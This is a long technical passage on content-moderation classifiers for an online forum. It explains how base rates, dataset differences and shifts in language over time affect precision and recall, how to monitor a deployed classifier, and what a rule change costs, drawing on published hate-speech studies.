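P(*x*) describes how common each kind of comment is. P(*y* | *x*) is the chance that annotators give label *y* to a comment of that kind. The base rate is P(*y*) for the label "violating", which is the sum of P(*x*) × P(violating | *x*) over all kinds of comment. In a held-out slice, all of these match the training data apart from sampling luck. In data from elsewhere, any of them can differ:

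| Change | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content shift | P(*x*) changes, P(*y* \| *x*) does not | In the gaming section, users talk constantly about killing opponents |
| Definition shift | P(*y* \| *x*) changes | A public dataset labels insults to cyclists as hate, and the forum does not |
| Change in the base rate | P(*y*) changes | Half of a benchmark's posts are violating, but only 1% of the forum's comments are |

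The base rate can't change alone, because it depends on the other two quantities. To isolate its effect, researchers usually assume that violating comments look the same in both places, as do clean comments, and that only the proportions differ.

Suppose the phrase "people like you" appears in 10% of violating comments and 0.5% of clean ones. In a balanced dataset, 95% of the comments that contain it are violating. On the forum, where violating comments are much rarer, 17% are. Neither the labels nor the forum's rule has changed, but a model that learned from the balanced data to flag the phrase would be wrong about five out of six forum comments that contain it.

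The three changes need different fixes. After a content shift, the model needs examples of the new material. A change in base rate may require only a new threshold. A definition shift makes some of the existing labels wrong, and more data labeled under the old definition will not help.

### What the base rate does to a benchmark score

The running classifier catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean comments. Even if those rates were the same on every dataset, its scores would vary widely, as the table shows. The shares of hateful tweets for the three public datasets come from *What Did You Learn To Hate?* by Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), who removed some categories, such as merely offensive tweets, from two of them.

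| Test data | Share violating | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balanced benchmark | 50% | 98.8% | 0.88 |
| Evalita (misogynous tweets) | 44.9% | 98.5% | 0.88 |
| Davidson | 25.6% | 96.5% | 0.87 |
| Founta | 7.2% | 86.1% | 0.83 |
| The forum | 1% | 45% | 0.57 |

If a forum compared a vendor's benchmark F1 of 0.88 with its own classifier's F1 of 0.57, it might buy a classifier no better than the one it already had.

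To estimate precision on its own traffic from a benchmark, the forum should put the benchmark's recall and rate of wrong flags into the precision formula with its own base rate of 1%, and ignore the benchmark's precision. This works only if the benchmark has plenty of clean posts. In a balanced set of 2,000 posts, a 1% rate of wrong flags means about 10 wrong flags among 1,000 clean posts. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, which would put precision on the forum between 31% and 63%.

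A better check is to run the classifier on a day of the forum's own comments and label a random 400 of those it flags. This measures precision to within about five percentage points without a benchmark.

Test data should have realistic class proportions, but training data need not. *Studying Generalisability across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that adding more non-abusive examples to make the training data more realistic may make a model do worse on other datasets.

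### Cross-dataset experiments up to 2023

In 2018, researchers began to train models on one dataset and test them on another. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) compares the early studies. Gröndahl and colleagues found that neural networks lost more than 30 points of macro F1, out of 100, when tested on a different collection of tweets. BERT did a little better in *Studying Generalisability across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, losing between 2 and 30 points depending on the pair of datasets.

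Differences in base rate muddy many of these comparisons. Hong and Gauch (2023), in *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge*, removed them by cutting six datasets so that half of the posts in each were harmful. They trained BERT on each dataset in turn:

| Training data | Source | F1 on the same dataset | Average F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Twitter | 0.92 | 0.64 |
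| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Offensive Reddit | Reddit | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Razavi | Usenet and other messages | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Talat and Hovy | Twitter | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The averages are calculated from the individual scores, but for Founta the paper gives 0.67 instead. On a balanced test set, a program that flagged every post would have an F1 of 0.67, so most of the models did no better than that on data from elsewhere.

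The highest score for a classifier tested on its own dataset is also doubtful. Hong and Gauch took the harmful Reddit posts from one collection and the harmless ones from another. Their model may have learned to tell the two collections apart, which would explain why it scored 0.93 on its own dataset and 0.62 on data from elsewhere.

Bourgeade and colleagues summarise a 2021 study by Fortuna and colleagues, who trained and tested models within and across many datasets. How well a model worked on other datasets depended most on the choice of model, its score on its own dataset and the type of content. Toxicity, abuse and offensiveness carried over more easily than hate speech, because they depend more on particular words.

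In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity correctly classified 94% of the tweets that Founta's annotators had labelled abusive. The same training data was not well suited to finding sexist or racist tweets. A forum can therefore expect a classifier trained elsewhere to be better at catching swearing and crude insults than at catching prejudice.

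Bourgeade and colleagues tested five language models on six collections of tweets. Models trained on Founta's hate speech data scored a macro F1 of 0.83 to 0.86 on Davidson's data, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for models trained on Davidson's. On Talat and Hovy's sexist tweets, the Founta models scored 0.51 to 0.61, compared with 0.86 to 0.87 for models trained on Talat and Hovy's data. Founta's data covers hate in general, and apparently little of it resembles the sexism in Talat and Hovy's.

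The result was the opposite on HatEval's tweets about immigrants, where models trained on HatEval scored 0.38 to 0.42 and models trained on Founta's data scored 0.57 to 0.69. Bourgeade and colleagues think that HatEval's own training and test tweets differ substantially, so even the official held-out set was in effect outside data. Korre and colleagues, in *Harmful Language Datasets*, also found that training on data from the same source as the test set is not always better.

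Seemann and colleagues chose three German datasets where they thought transfer was most likely to succeed. All three came from the GermEval competitions and had almost identical categories and similar guidelines. Simple word-count models trained on the 2018 data did as well on the 2019 test set as models trained on the 2019 data. On the 2021 test set they lost 3.2 points of macro F1. Models trained on the 2021 data lost 8.2 points on the 2018 test set and 5.2 on the 2019 one.

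The 2021 posts came from Facebook instead of Twitter. Their annotators had also considered the surrounding conversation, which the published dataset leaves out, and the abusive category covered more kinds of abuse. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences, but it does show that small differences between datasets can lower scores.

### Newer tests

All of those experiments trained models on one artificially assembled dataset and tested them on another. To measure performance on ordinary traffic, Tonneau and colleagues tested public hate speech models, Perspective and two general-purpose language models on HateDay, their random sample of one day's tweets. Mean average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's simple test sentences.

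They conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate real performance. That is right for anyone who wants to deploy a classifier, but much of the drop may come from the lower base rate alone. Average precision falls as violations become rarer. Suppose 20% of the academic posts were hateful. A classifier with 40% precision there would have about 2% precision on tweets of which 0.7% are hateful, even if it told hateful posts from harmless ones just as well. The fall from 40% to 9.4% therefore doesn't prove that the models generalize poorly to new content.

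Comparing two models on the same tweets avoids this difficulty, because the base rate is then the same for both. On Indonesian academic data, the best open-source model had an average precision of 90.2% and Perspective had 65.5%. On Indonesian tweets in HateDay, the ranking reversed, with 3.5% for the open-source model and 11.1% for Perspective. The base rate can't explain this reversal. The open-source model had probably learned the peculiarities of the academic datasets, some of which may have been in its training data.

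Tonneau and colleagues found two main reasons for the poor results. Offensive tweets that were not hateful made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample of 20,000. Such tweets also outnumbered hateful ones, by a factor ranging from 2.5 in French to 19 in Portuguese. On the forum, the equivalent would be many flags on rude comments that its harassment rule permits.

The other reason was that the academic datasets had a different mix of targets from Twitter. Political groups were the target of 66% of the hateful tweets in German, but academic datasets contain much less political hate than Twitter did in most of the languages and countries studied. The closer a language's academic datasets came to the mix on Twitter, the better the models did, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. The amount of labelled data made no significant difference. The correlation is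 a rough guide, because there were few samples and the Kenyan one contained only 31 hateful tweets. Still, it suggests that the forum should choose outside data that matches whom its users attack, and worry less about size.

Newer and larger models transfer better. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, trained a range of models on each of three datasets and tested them on four others. They reported ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate:

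| Training data | BERT, same dataset | BERT, four others | Gemma 3 27B, same dataset | Gemma 3 27B, four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.913 | 0.889 |
| HateXplain | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.915 | 0.864 |
| Stormfront (a white supremacist forum) | 0.845 | 0.665 | 0.950 | 0.862 |

BERT lost between 0.13 and 0.18. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, lost between 0.02 and 0.09. Part of Gemma's advantage may be false, because the general text Google trained it on could include these public test sets.

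Larger models did not always transfer well either. When trained on HateXplain, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model fell from 0.924 on that dataset to 0.658 on other data, though it transferred almost perfectly when trained on Measuring Hate Speech. The paper's own method, in which a language model answers a ten-question checklist about each post, usually lost a smaller share of its original score than ordinary training did.

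A classifier with a good ROC AUC on data from elsewhere may also need a new threshold there. Girón and colleagues chose ROC AUC partly because a builder can set a new threshold with a small amount of data.

Classifiers for chatbot conversations have the same problem with differing definitions, which is why Qwen3Guard needed its loose mode for permissive benchmarks and its strict mode for Aegis.

### Separating a different definition from different content

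If a classifier has an F1 of 0.80 on its own held-out test set and 0.50 on posts from another site, the gap may come from different content, a different base rate, a different definition or all three. Bourgeade and colleagues acknowledge that only re-annotating all their datasets under one scheme would remove the inconsistencies between them, and they accept those inconsistencies as a fixed part of their experiment. We therefore can't tell from their cross-dataset scores how much of each loss was due to definitions.

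The forum can find out with a modest amount of labelling:

1. Draw a random sample of the outside posts, say 1,000, that already have labels from the other site.
2. Mix in some comments from the forum's own test set.
3. Have the forum's annotators label everything under the forum's guideline, without seeing the original labels or the classifier's scores.
4. Score the classifier on the outside posts twice, once against the original labels and once against the new ones.

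The results might look like this:

| Posts | Labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forum's test set | Forum's definition | 0.80 |
| Outside sample | Other site's definition | 0.50 |
| The same outside sample | Forum's definition | 0.65 |

The last two rows use the same classifier and posts, so the difference of 0.15 comes from the labels. The classifier often applied the forum's rule correctly but was scored against a different rule. The other 0.15, from 0.65 to 0.80, must come from the content or the base rate.

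Simple arithmetic can show whether the base rate explains the remaining gap. Suppose the forum's test set is 20% violating, and precision and recall there are both 80%. The classifier then wrongly flags 5% of clean posts. If only 7% of the outside posts are violating under the forum's definition, a classifier with the same recall and the same rate of wrong flags will have a precision of 55% and an F1 of 0.65. In that case the base rate explains the whole remaining gap, and the forum doesn't need any new training examples. If 20% of the outside posts are violating too, the gap must come from differences in content.

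The forum's own comments are included as a control. Annotators do not always reproduce earlier labels, even under the same definition, as the crowdworkers who relabelled Davidson's posts showed. If the new labels on the forum's comments also differ from the old ones, part of the 0.15 comes from label noise, not from the other site's definition.

A sample of 1,000 posts is also small when violations are rare. If 7% of posts break the rules, the sample will contain about 70 violations, and a measured recall of 80% could be off by about nine points in either direction. The forum can get a more precise estimate by oversampling the posts that the other site or the classifier marked, then weighting the results to correct for it.

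A result from HateDay fits the idea that differing definitions account for some of these gaps. In Nigeria, an open-source classifier had an average precision of 30.9% against Perspective's 8.6%, although Perspective beat the open-source models in the United States and India. Tonneau and colleagues based their annotation guidelines partly on the definition used to train the Nigerian classifier. But that classifier had also learned from Nigerian tweets, so shared content may explain some of its lead, and relabelling would show how much.

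Sometimes no threshold can make up for a mismatch between a classifier and new data. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective on tweets from members of the US Congress, which researchers had labelled for political incivility. Perspective's F1 never rose above 0.33 at any threshold. A politician can be uncivil without being toxic in Jigsaw's sense, but speeches and slogans also differ from the comments Perspective was trained on. The forum would want to know which difference was responsible before paying for more labels.

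### Training on several datasets at once

Training on several datasets might cancel out some of the peculiarities a model may learn from any one of them. In their review of the field, *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, Shahi and Majchrzak (2025) note that combining datasets can improve classifiers. The simplest way to combine them is to map every dataset's labels to "violating" and "not violating" and pool the posts.

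Pooling training data works well when the datasets are already alike. Seemann and colleagues gained 2.5 points on the 2018 German test set and 3.7 on the 2019 one by merging the training data from those two years. Adding the 2021 data did not improve results on those test sets any further. On the 2021 test set, a model trained on all three years was 1.9 points worse than one trained on the 2021 data alone, because the earlier labels, made under a different scheme, diluted the 2021 labels.

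Some of the larger gains in other studies may not be real. Bourgeade and colleagues trained models on four pooled datasets about hostility to women and tested them on one of the four, Evalita. Macro F1 was 15 to 18 points higher than with training on Evalita alone. But HatEval, another of the four, took most of its tweets about women from Evalita and a sister dataset, so the pooled training data may have included some of the test tweets.

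Pooling Founta's and Davidson's data gave them a more modest and more believable result. On Talat and Hovy's racist tweets, models scored 0.57 to 0.70 when trained on Davidson's data, 0.72 to 0.76 when trained on Founta's, and 0.70 to 0.74 when trained on both. Pooling did about as well as the better dataset and much better than the worse one, which is useful to a forum that doesn't know in advance which dataset suits it.

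Pooling also puts contradictory labels into the training data. Evalita's annotators looked only for misogyny, so a racist tweet there can count as normal, while the same tweet in Founta's data would be labelled hateful. Multi-task training avoids part of this problem. Yuan and Rizoiu (2022), in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, gave one BERT model a separate output for each dataset, so each output learned its own dataset's labels while the shared part of the network learned from all of them.

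To imitate a new platform, Yuan and Rizoiu trained on eight datasets and tested on a ninth that the model had never seen, then repeated this for each of the nine. For the unseen dataset they trained a fresh output on the pooled data from the other eight, with the shared network frozen. The table gives macro F1 for this model and for the best model trained on only one of the other datasets:

| Unseen test data | Best single dataset | Multi-task training |
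|---|---|---|
| Gab | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Reddit | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Stormfront | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Davidson | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| HatEval | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Fox News comments | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Tweets by US public figures | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Mandl (tweets) | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Talat and Hovy | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Multi-task training beat training on the best single dataset (middle column) in seven of the nine tests, mostly by between 0.04 and 0.12. That is a strong result, because a forum could identify the best single dataset only after labelling some of its own comments.

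The two highest scores, on the Gab and Reddit datasets, overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar data. The same research team built both datasets with similar keywords and the same crowdsourcing platform, so a model trained on one has already trained on data similar to the other. On the other seven datasets, multi-task training never scored above 0.68.

The classifier did badly on Talat and Hovy's tweets, where the paper reports scores of 0.38 in one comparison and 0.50 in another. Yuan and Rizoiu attribute this to the dataset's very specific labelling, and suggest that a general model does worse when the target definition is unusual. A forum with an unusual rule should expect the same. Adding more datasets won't solve the problem, because when Yuan and Rizoiu added other datasets to the training data for a known target, the improvement shrank after about five.

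The shared network can also learn a related task instead of training on another hate speech dataset. Hong and Gauch trained BERT to recognise emotions in Reddit comments at the same time as hate speech. The average F1 on other datasets rose for all six training sets, with the largest gain for Kumar's Facebook posts, from 0.665 to 0.722. The two datasets don't need a shared definition of hate speech, because the emotion dataset doesn't label it. However, the best average was still only 0.757, not far above the 0.67 that comes from flagging everything.

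Training on labels from the target platform improves results more than any of these methods. On HatEval, a multi-task model scored 0.64 when trained without HatEval tweets and 0.75 when trained with them. Markov and colleagues saw a much larger improvement when they added OpenAI's own traffic to their training data.

The forum should therefore use outside data to train the shared network, and add a separate output that learns only from the forum's own labels. The relabelling test can help the forum choose which datasets to include. If its annotators reverse a large share of a dataset's labels, the forum should relabel that dataset or leave it out.

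## Detecting when a deployed classifier goes out of date

Comments posted after a classifier is deployed will differ from its training data, as comments from another source do. The forum's users will take up new subjects and new insults, while the model keeps applying what it learned in training. The forum's operators know when they change their own rule, but they have to monitor comments to detect a shift in content.

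### How a classifier falls behind

Some decline comes from ordinary words becoming insults. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) filtered more than 20,000 candidates down to 19 English words that have both a harmless and a derogatory sense. Words like "snowflake" and "ratchet" keep their old meanings, so a forum that blocked them would remove comments about the weather and tools. If a classifier was trained before the derogatory sense spread, its training data contains only the harmless one.

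News events bring new targets and new subjects of abuse. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, give the example of a doctored video from 2020 that appeared to show the Al Jazeera journalist Ghada Oueiss naked in a jacuzzi. It led to a flood of hateful messages about a subject few classifiers would have associated with abuse. Users also deliberately switch to coded terms or new spellings once a platform starts removing the old ones.

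Suppose 1,000 of the forum's 10,000 daily violations switch to a coded term and the classifier catches none of them. It still catches 80% of the other 9,000, so recall falls from 80% to 72%. The number of wrong flags stays at 9,900, so precision falls only from 45% to 42%, a change that moderators who review flagged comments would hardly notice.

### Why a random test slice hides the decline

A random test set hides change over time. If a builder shuffles 20 months of comments before splitting them, and a new insult appeared in month 18, some comments containing it land in the training set and others in the test set. The model is then tested on vocabulary it has already learned, but after deployment it will encounter new terms. A chronological split, with the earlier comments used for training and the later ones for testing, avoids this.

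Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, compared the two methods on comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had rejected 16,850 of the 256,173 comments. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from before the last eight months, and another on the same number of comments drawn from the whole period. They tested both on the same comments from the last eight months, none of which was in either training set. F1 was 0.590 for the classifier trained on earlier comments and 0.632 for the other. The gap widened when the pandemic began:

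| Test month | F1, trained on the whole period | F1, trained on earlier comments only |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 |

"Corona" appeared about 3,000 times in the comments from March and April 2020. These classifiers relied on the frequencies of common words and word pairs, so they could not use a word missing from their training data. A pretrained language model's performance might have dropped less. The labels were moderators' decisions, so some of the drop may also have come from moderators judging pandemic comments differently.

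Justen and colleagues then divided the data into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on blocks later than the training block, but by little or nothing on earlier ones. They suggest this difference arises because news coverage builds on older stories, so later comments still contain much of the earlier vocabulary.

### How large the losses are

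Jin and colleagues compared random and chronological splits on five datasets in four languages. They kept the share of abusive posts the same in the training and test sets, so a change in the base rate can't explain the losses. The table gives macro F1, out of 100, for RoBERTa on the English data and BERT on the rest:

| Data | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
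| Talat and Hovy's racist and sexist tweets (English) | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Hate against immigrants, Muslims and Roma (Italian) | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Hate speech (Spanish) | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Sexist posts (Chinese) | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| Founta's abusive tweets (English) | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

Founta's data lost little because hardly anything could change in ten days. The Chinese data covers eight years, so time alone doesn't determine the loss. Its collectors searched for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", and sexist posts found that way are about much the same things from year to year. Talat and Hovy's search terms included the hashtag of an Australian cooking show, and tweets insulting its contestants appeared mainly in the later part of the data. A model that had never seen the contestants' names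 tended to classify these tweets as harmless.

The loss of 16.9 points therefore partly reflects how Talat and Hovy collected their tweets. Other researchers had already trained a second model on 11 hate speech datasets. Removing the topic-specific words reduced that model's loss from 12.9 points to 9.7, but also lowered most of the scores. The random-split score was probably too high, because two users wrote most of the hateful tweets in this dataset. A forum could still see losses this large if a television show or an election suddenly gave its users new people to insult.

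The second model also showed that an outdated classifier may miss many more abusive tweets. Its recall on these tweets fell from 84.0% with the random split to 40.2% with the chronological one, while its precision rose from 82.6% to 88.0%. A platform that monitored only precision would have concluded that the classifier was improving.

In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) trained two models on Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma from 2015 to 2017, then tested them on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over the six months, precision fell while recall tended to rise. F1 fell by 0.227 for AlBERTo, a version of BERT for Italian tweets, and by 0.284 for a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. The subjects of the tweets changed almost monthly, and in January 2019 the main one was a rescue ship that the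 Italian government would not allow into port.

Both models' performance declined less when the researchers trained them on data from recent months, which suggests that the age of the training data was part of the problem. However, the share of hateful tweets also fell over the test months, which lowers precision and F1 by itself. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from each cause.

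### Do large language models escape the problem?

A large language model is trained on far more text than any forum can label, and much of it may be recent. Jin and colleagues simply asked OpenAssistant, a 30-billion-parameter model, whether tweets were abusive. On Talat and Hovy's data, it scored 7.2 points higher on the later tweets than on the random slice. The researchers suspect that the later tweets were easier because more of them contained swearing. OpenAssistant had also been trained after all these tweets were written.

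In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of 20 language models, including GPT-4o and Perspective, on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, without further training. GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.762 for 2017 to 0.603 for 2022, while its F1 on harmless posts stayed at about 0.74. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that language models do not generalise well as hate speech changes.

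The paper's figures suggest that most of GPT-4o's decline may instead reflect a fall in the share of hateful posts in the data. FLAN-T5-small never labelled a post hateful, so its F1 on harmless posts depends only on how common those posts were. That score rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022, which implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to about 29%. Given those shares, GPT-4o's F1 scores on the two classes correspond to a recall of about 81% in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. If neither rate had changed, the smaller share of hateful posts alone would have reduced its F1 on hateful posts to about 0.64.

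By this rough calculation, the experiment is weak evidence that GPT-4o had become worse at catching hate. It also can't show how well a large model classifies posts written after its training, because GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023.

A second experiment in *Hatevolution* tested the effect of new vocabulary more directly, using 341 pairs of sentences that differed in one word. One sentence in each pair used a recently coined word, or a word with a recently acquired meaning, in place of an older synonym. Six of the 20 models labelled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. New vocabulary can therefore change a model's label, although some of these changes may come from general sensitivity to wording, since any substitution can move a borderline sentence across the threshold.

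A model's rank on four standard hate speech benchmarks also did not predict its rank in either experiment. Most correlations were negative, but none differed clearly from zero. A forum that replaces its classifier with a large language model should therefore monitor the new model as closely as the old one.

### What to monitor after deployment

The most reliable check is a fresh random sample of the forum's comments, labelled by people who can't see the classifier's scores. It can reveal both missed violations and wrong flags, and it measures the base rate. Annotators should write down what each missed violation was about, since several misses with the same unfamiliar word point to a new insult.

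The base rate matters because precision can fall for reasons that call for different responses. Suppose precision drops from 45% to 35% and the number of flags drops from 17,900 to about 15,300 a day. Violations may have fallen by a third, to about 6,700 a day, while the classifier worked as well as before, or violations may have stayed at 10,000 a day while recall fell to about 53%. The flagged comments would look the same either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires a sample that includes unflagged comments. If precision had fallen because the classifier was flagging more innocent comments, the number of flags would have risen to about 22,900 a day.

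The forum also needs to know whether its annotators' judgments have changed. It can ask them to relabel the same few hundred gold-set comments every quarter without seeing the earlier labels. If the new labels differ, an apparent decline in the classifier may come from the annotators, much as Meta's better reviewer training made nudity on Instagram appear more common. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a gold set that experts label. Each published version stays fixed, and each label is tied to a particular version of the policy. Between versions of the gold set, the system looks for content unlike anything already in it and sends that content to the experts. The forum should do the same, because a fixed gold set can't contain insults invented later.

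Appeals are easy for the forum to monitor, but they cover only the comments that it removed. Suppose that the forum removes everything the classifier flags, and that 10% of users whose comments were wrongly removed appeal, along with 5% of users whose comments were rightly removed. If moderators decide every appeal correctly, the forum gets 1,390 appeals a day and overturns 71% of them. If extra wrong flags cut precision to 35%, appeals rise to about 1,890 and the overturn rate to 79%. If recall falls from 80% to 70% instead, appeals fall slightly, to 1,340, and the overturn rate is 74%. Users don't appeal when the forum fails to remove their comments, so the forum should treat a jump in appeals as a warning, but it can't tell from a steady number whether the classifier has gone out of date.

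A stronger model can help find missed violations. The forum could run a large language model on 10,000 random comments a day, too few to replace the classifier but enough for a comparison. If the stronger model were always right, it would find about 140 violations a week that the classifier had missed. If the classifier's recall fell to 70%, that number would rise to about 210. Total disagreement between the models would rise by a much smaller proportion, from about 830 comments a week to 900, because most disagreements are comments the classifier wrongly flagged. Annotators should still check a sample of the disagreements, because the stronger model also makes mistakes. The comparison will not reveal new insults that both models miss.

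### How many labels it takes

To compare a rate in two periods, the forum needs about this many labelled items in each period:

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates before and after the change. The figure 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% significance level and 80% power. With these, the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detects a real change of the assumed size 80% of the time.

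| Change to detect | Needed in each period |
|---|---|
| Precision falls from 45% to 35% | About 370 flagged comments |
| Precision falls from 45% to 43% | About 9,700 flagged comments |
| Recall falls from 80% to 70% | About 290 violations, or 29,000 random comments |

Monitoring precision takes few labels because the forum can sample the flagged comments. Monitoring recall takes many more because only 1 in 100 comments is a violation, so the forum has to label 29,000 random comments to find 290.

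Labelling errors distort these samples as well as the training data, so two more people should check each comment that the first annotator marks. At the error rates assumed earlier, that takes about 1,040 extra labels for the 29,000 comments. If annotators and the classifier tend to miss the same subtle comments, measured recall will still be too high.

The forum can label fewer comments by sampling high-scoring ones more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It favours content that many people viewed or that a safety model scored as risky, then weights each sampled item to correct for its higher chance of selection. The estimate therefore remains unbiased even if the safety model's scores are poor.

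For the forum, suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 violations missed each day are among the 32,100 unflagged comments with the highest scores. Labelling about 11,000 comments (800 flagged, 2,400 of those 32,100 and 7,800 of the rest) would measure recall about as precisely as labelling 29,000 random comments. The saving shrinks when the classifier goes out of date, because comments with a new insult may get low scores and end up in the lowest-scoring group. This makes the estimate less precise, so a widening margin of error is a warning that the classifier may be out of date.

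Pinterest also uses a large language model to label the sample, which Dobi and colleagues say costs less than a tenth as much as human review. They warn that, because violations are rare, even a small increase in harmless content wrongly marked as violating would look like an increase in violations. So when the system raises an alert, the team relabels the same items and has experts check those that most affect the estimate before accepting the change as real.

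If precision falls by two percentage points a month, a monthly sample of 370 will rarely detect a difference from the month before, but comparing each month with the first month after launch would probably reveal the decline after about five months. If the forum tests weekly at 5% significance, it should also expect one or two false reports of a decline every year. A second sample the following week would show that most of them were false, at little cost.

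### When Perspective changed without notice

A provider that keeps its classifier current can cause a different problem for its users. Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years, which was reasonable given how quickly slurs and coded language change. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that users could not stay on an earlier version and that Jigsaw published no changelog. It announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all.

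*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had scored the sentences with Perspective before September 2020 and split each one into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model to see whether it completes them with toxic text. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same text again, counting a prompt as toxic if its score was above 0.5.

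About 10,000 prompts were no longer classified as toxic, and 232 were newly classified as toxic. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which is a 46% reduction, although the paper reports 49%. Many of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, while scores for some prompts with compound swear words rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7. The new version was probably better, but its scores were not comparable with the old ones.

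The change also affected HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ranks language models on many tests, including how toxic their output is. HELM had used Perspective to score each model's text when it added the model, and kept those scores, so by April 2023 the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved text from all 37 models, 13 models' toxicity scores changed, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd.

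Research papers had the same problem. One paper reported that its method for making language models less toxic scored 33.2% on a measure of worst-case toxicity. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months after a conference accepted the paper and got 23.6%. A rival method tested at that later date could have appeared to beat the published result without being any better.

A forum that relied on an outside classifier could be misled in the same way. If it removed every comment scoring above 0.5, an update to the classifier might sharply reduce removals overnight, and the forum might conclude that its users had become more polite. Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. The forum could rescore its own control set every week. If the scores of these unchanged comments move, the classifier has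 changed. The forum should also store the date of every score, and the classifier's version if the provider gives one.

When the forum updates its own classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same comments for a few weeks. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in the number of flags comes from the users or from the update. It will also have to choose a new threshold, since the same score may no longer mean the same thing.

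Perspective's closure makes the loss of comparability permanent. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service, and nobody will be able to repeat those papers' measurements after it shuts down. They have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets as a fixed reference. They also warn that OpenAI offers its moderation classifier under a single "latest" name and may change the model without changing the name.

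Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another service. A forum that still uses Perspective should score a labelled set of its own comments before the shutdown, so that it can test any replacement on the same comments and see which decisions would change.

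## Costing a change of rules

When the forum changes a rule, some correct labels become wrong, even though the comments haven't changed. Suppose its harassment rule bans all personal insults, and the forum decides to exempt insults to public figures about their public conduct. "The transport minister is an idiot for cancelling the night buses" used to be a violation and is now allowed. The classifier will keep flagging it because it was trained on the old labels, and retraining it on them would not fix this.

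Suppose also that the forum now trains on 40,000 comments chosen by active learning, 16,000 of them labelled "violating". OpenAI's team reached the same 40% share with this method. If half of the 16,000 are insults to public figures, the exemption makes 8,000 labels wrong, or 20% of the training set. The same share of labels changed in Lu and colleagues' dataset, but they applied four exemptions at once, including one for purely legal information and one for factual discussion of a single person. In a random sample of the forum's comments, an exemption could change at most about 1% of labels, because it only turns violations into allowed comments.

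Adding new examples without relabelling the old ones doesn't solve the problem. If the forum labels 2,000 recent insults to public figures as allowed but keeps the old labels on 8,000 others, 80% of such comments in its data will still carry the old label. The forum would need more than 8,000 new examples to outnumber them, which would cost at least as much as relabelling the old ones.

### Rewriting the guideline and relabelling

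The rule's writers first have to define who counts as a public figure. A minister clearly does, but a local councillor or a streamer with 3,000 followers may not. The writers also have to decide whether the exemption covers remarks about a politician's family or appearance, and add worked examples of each.

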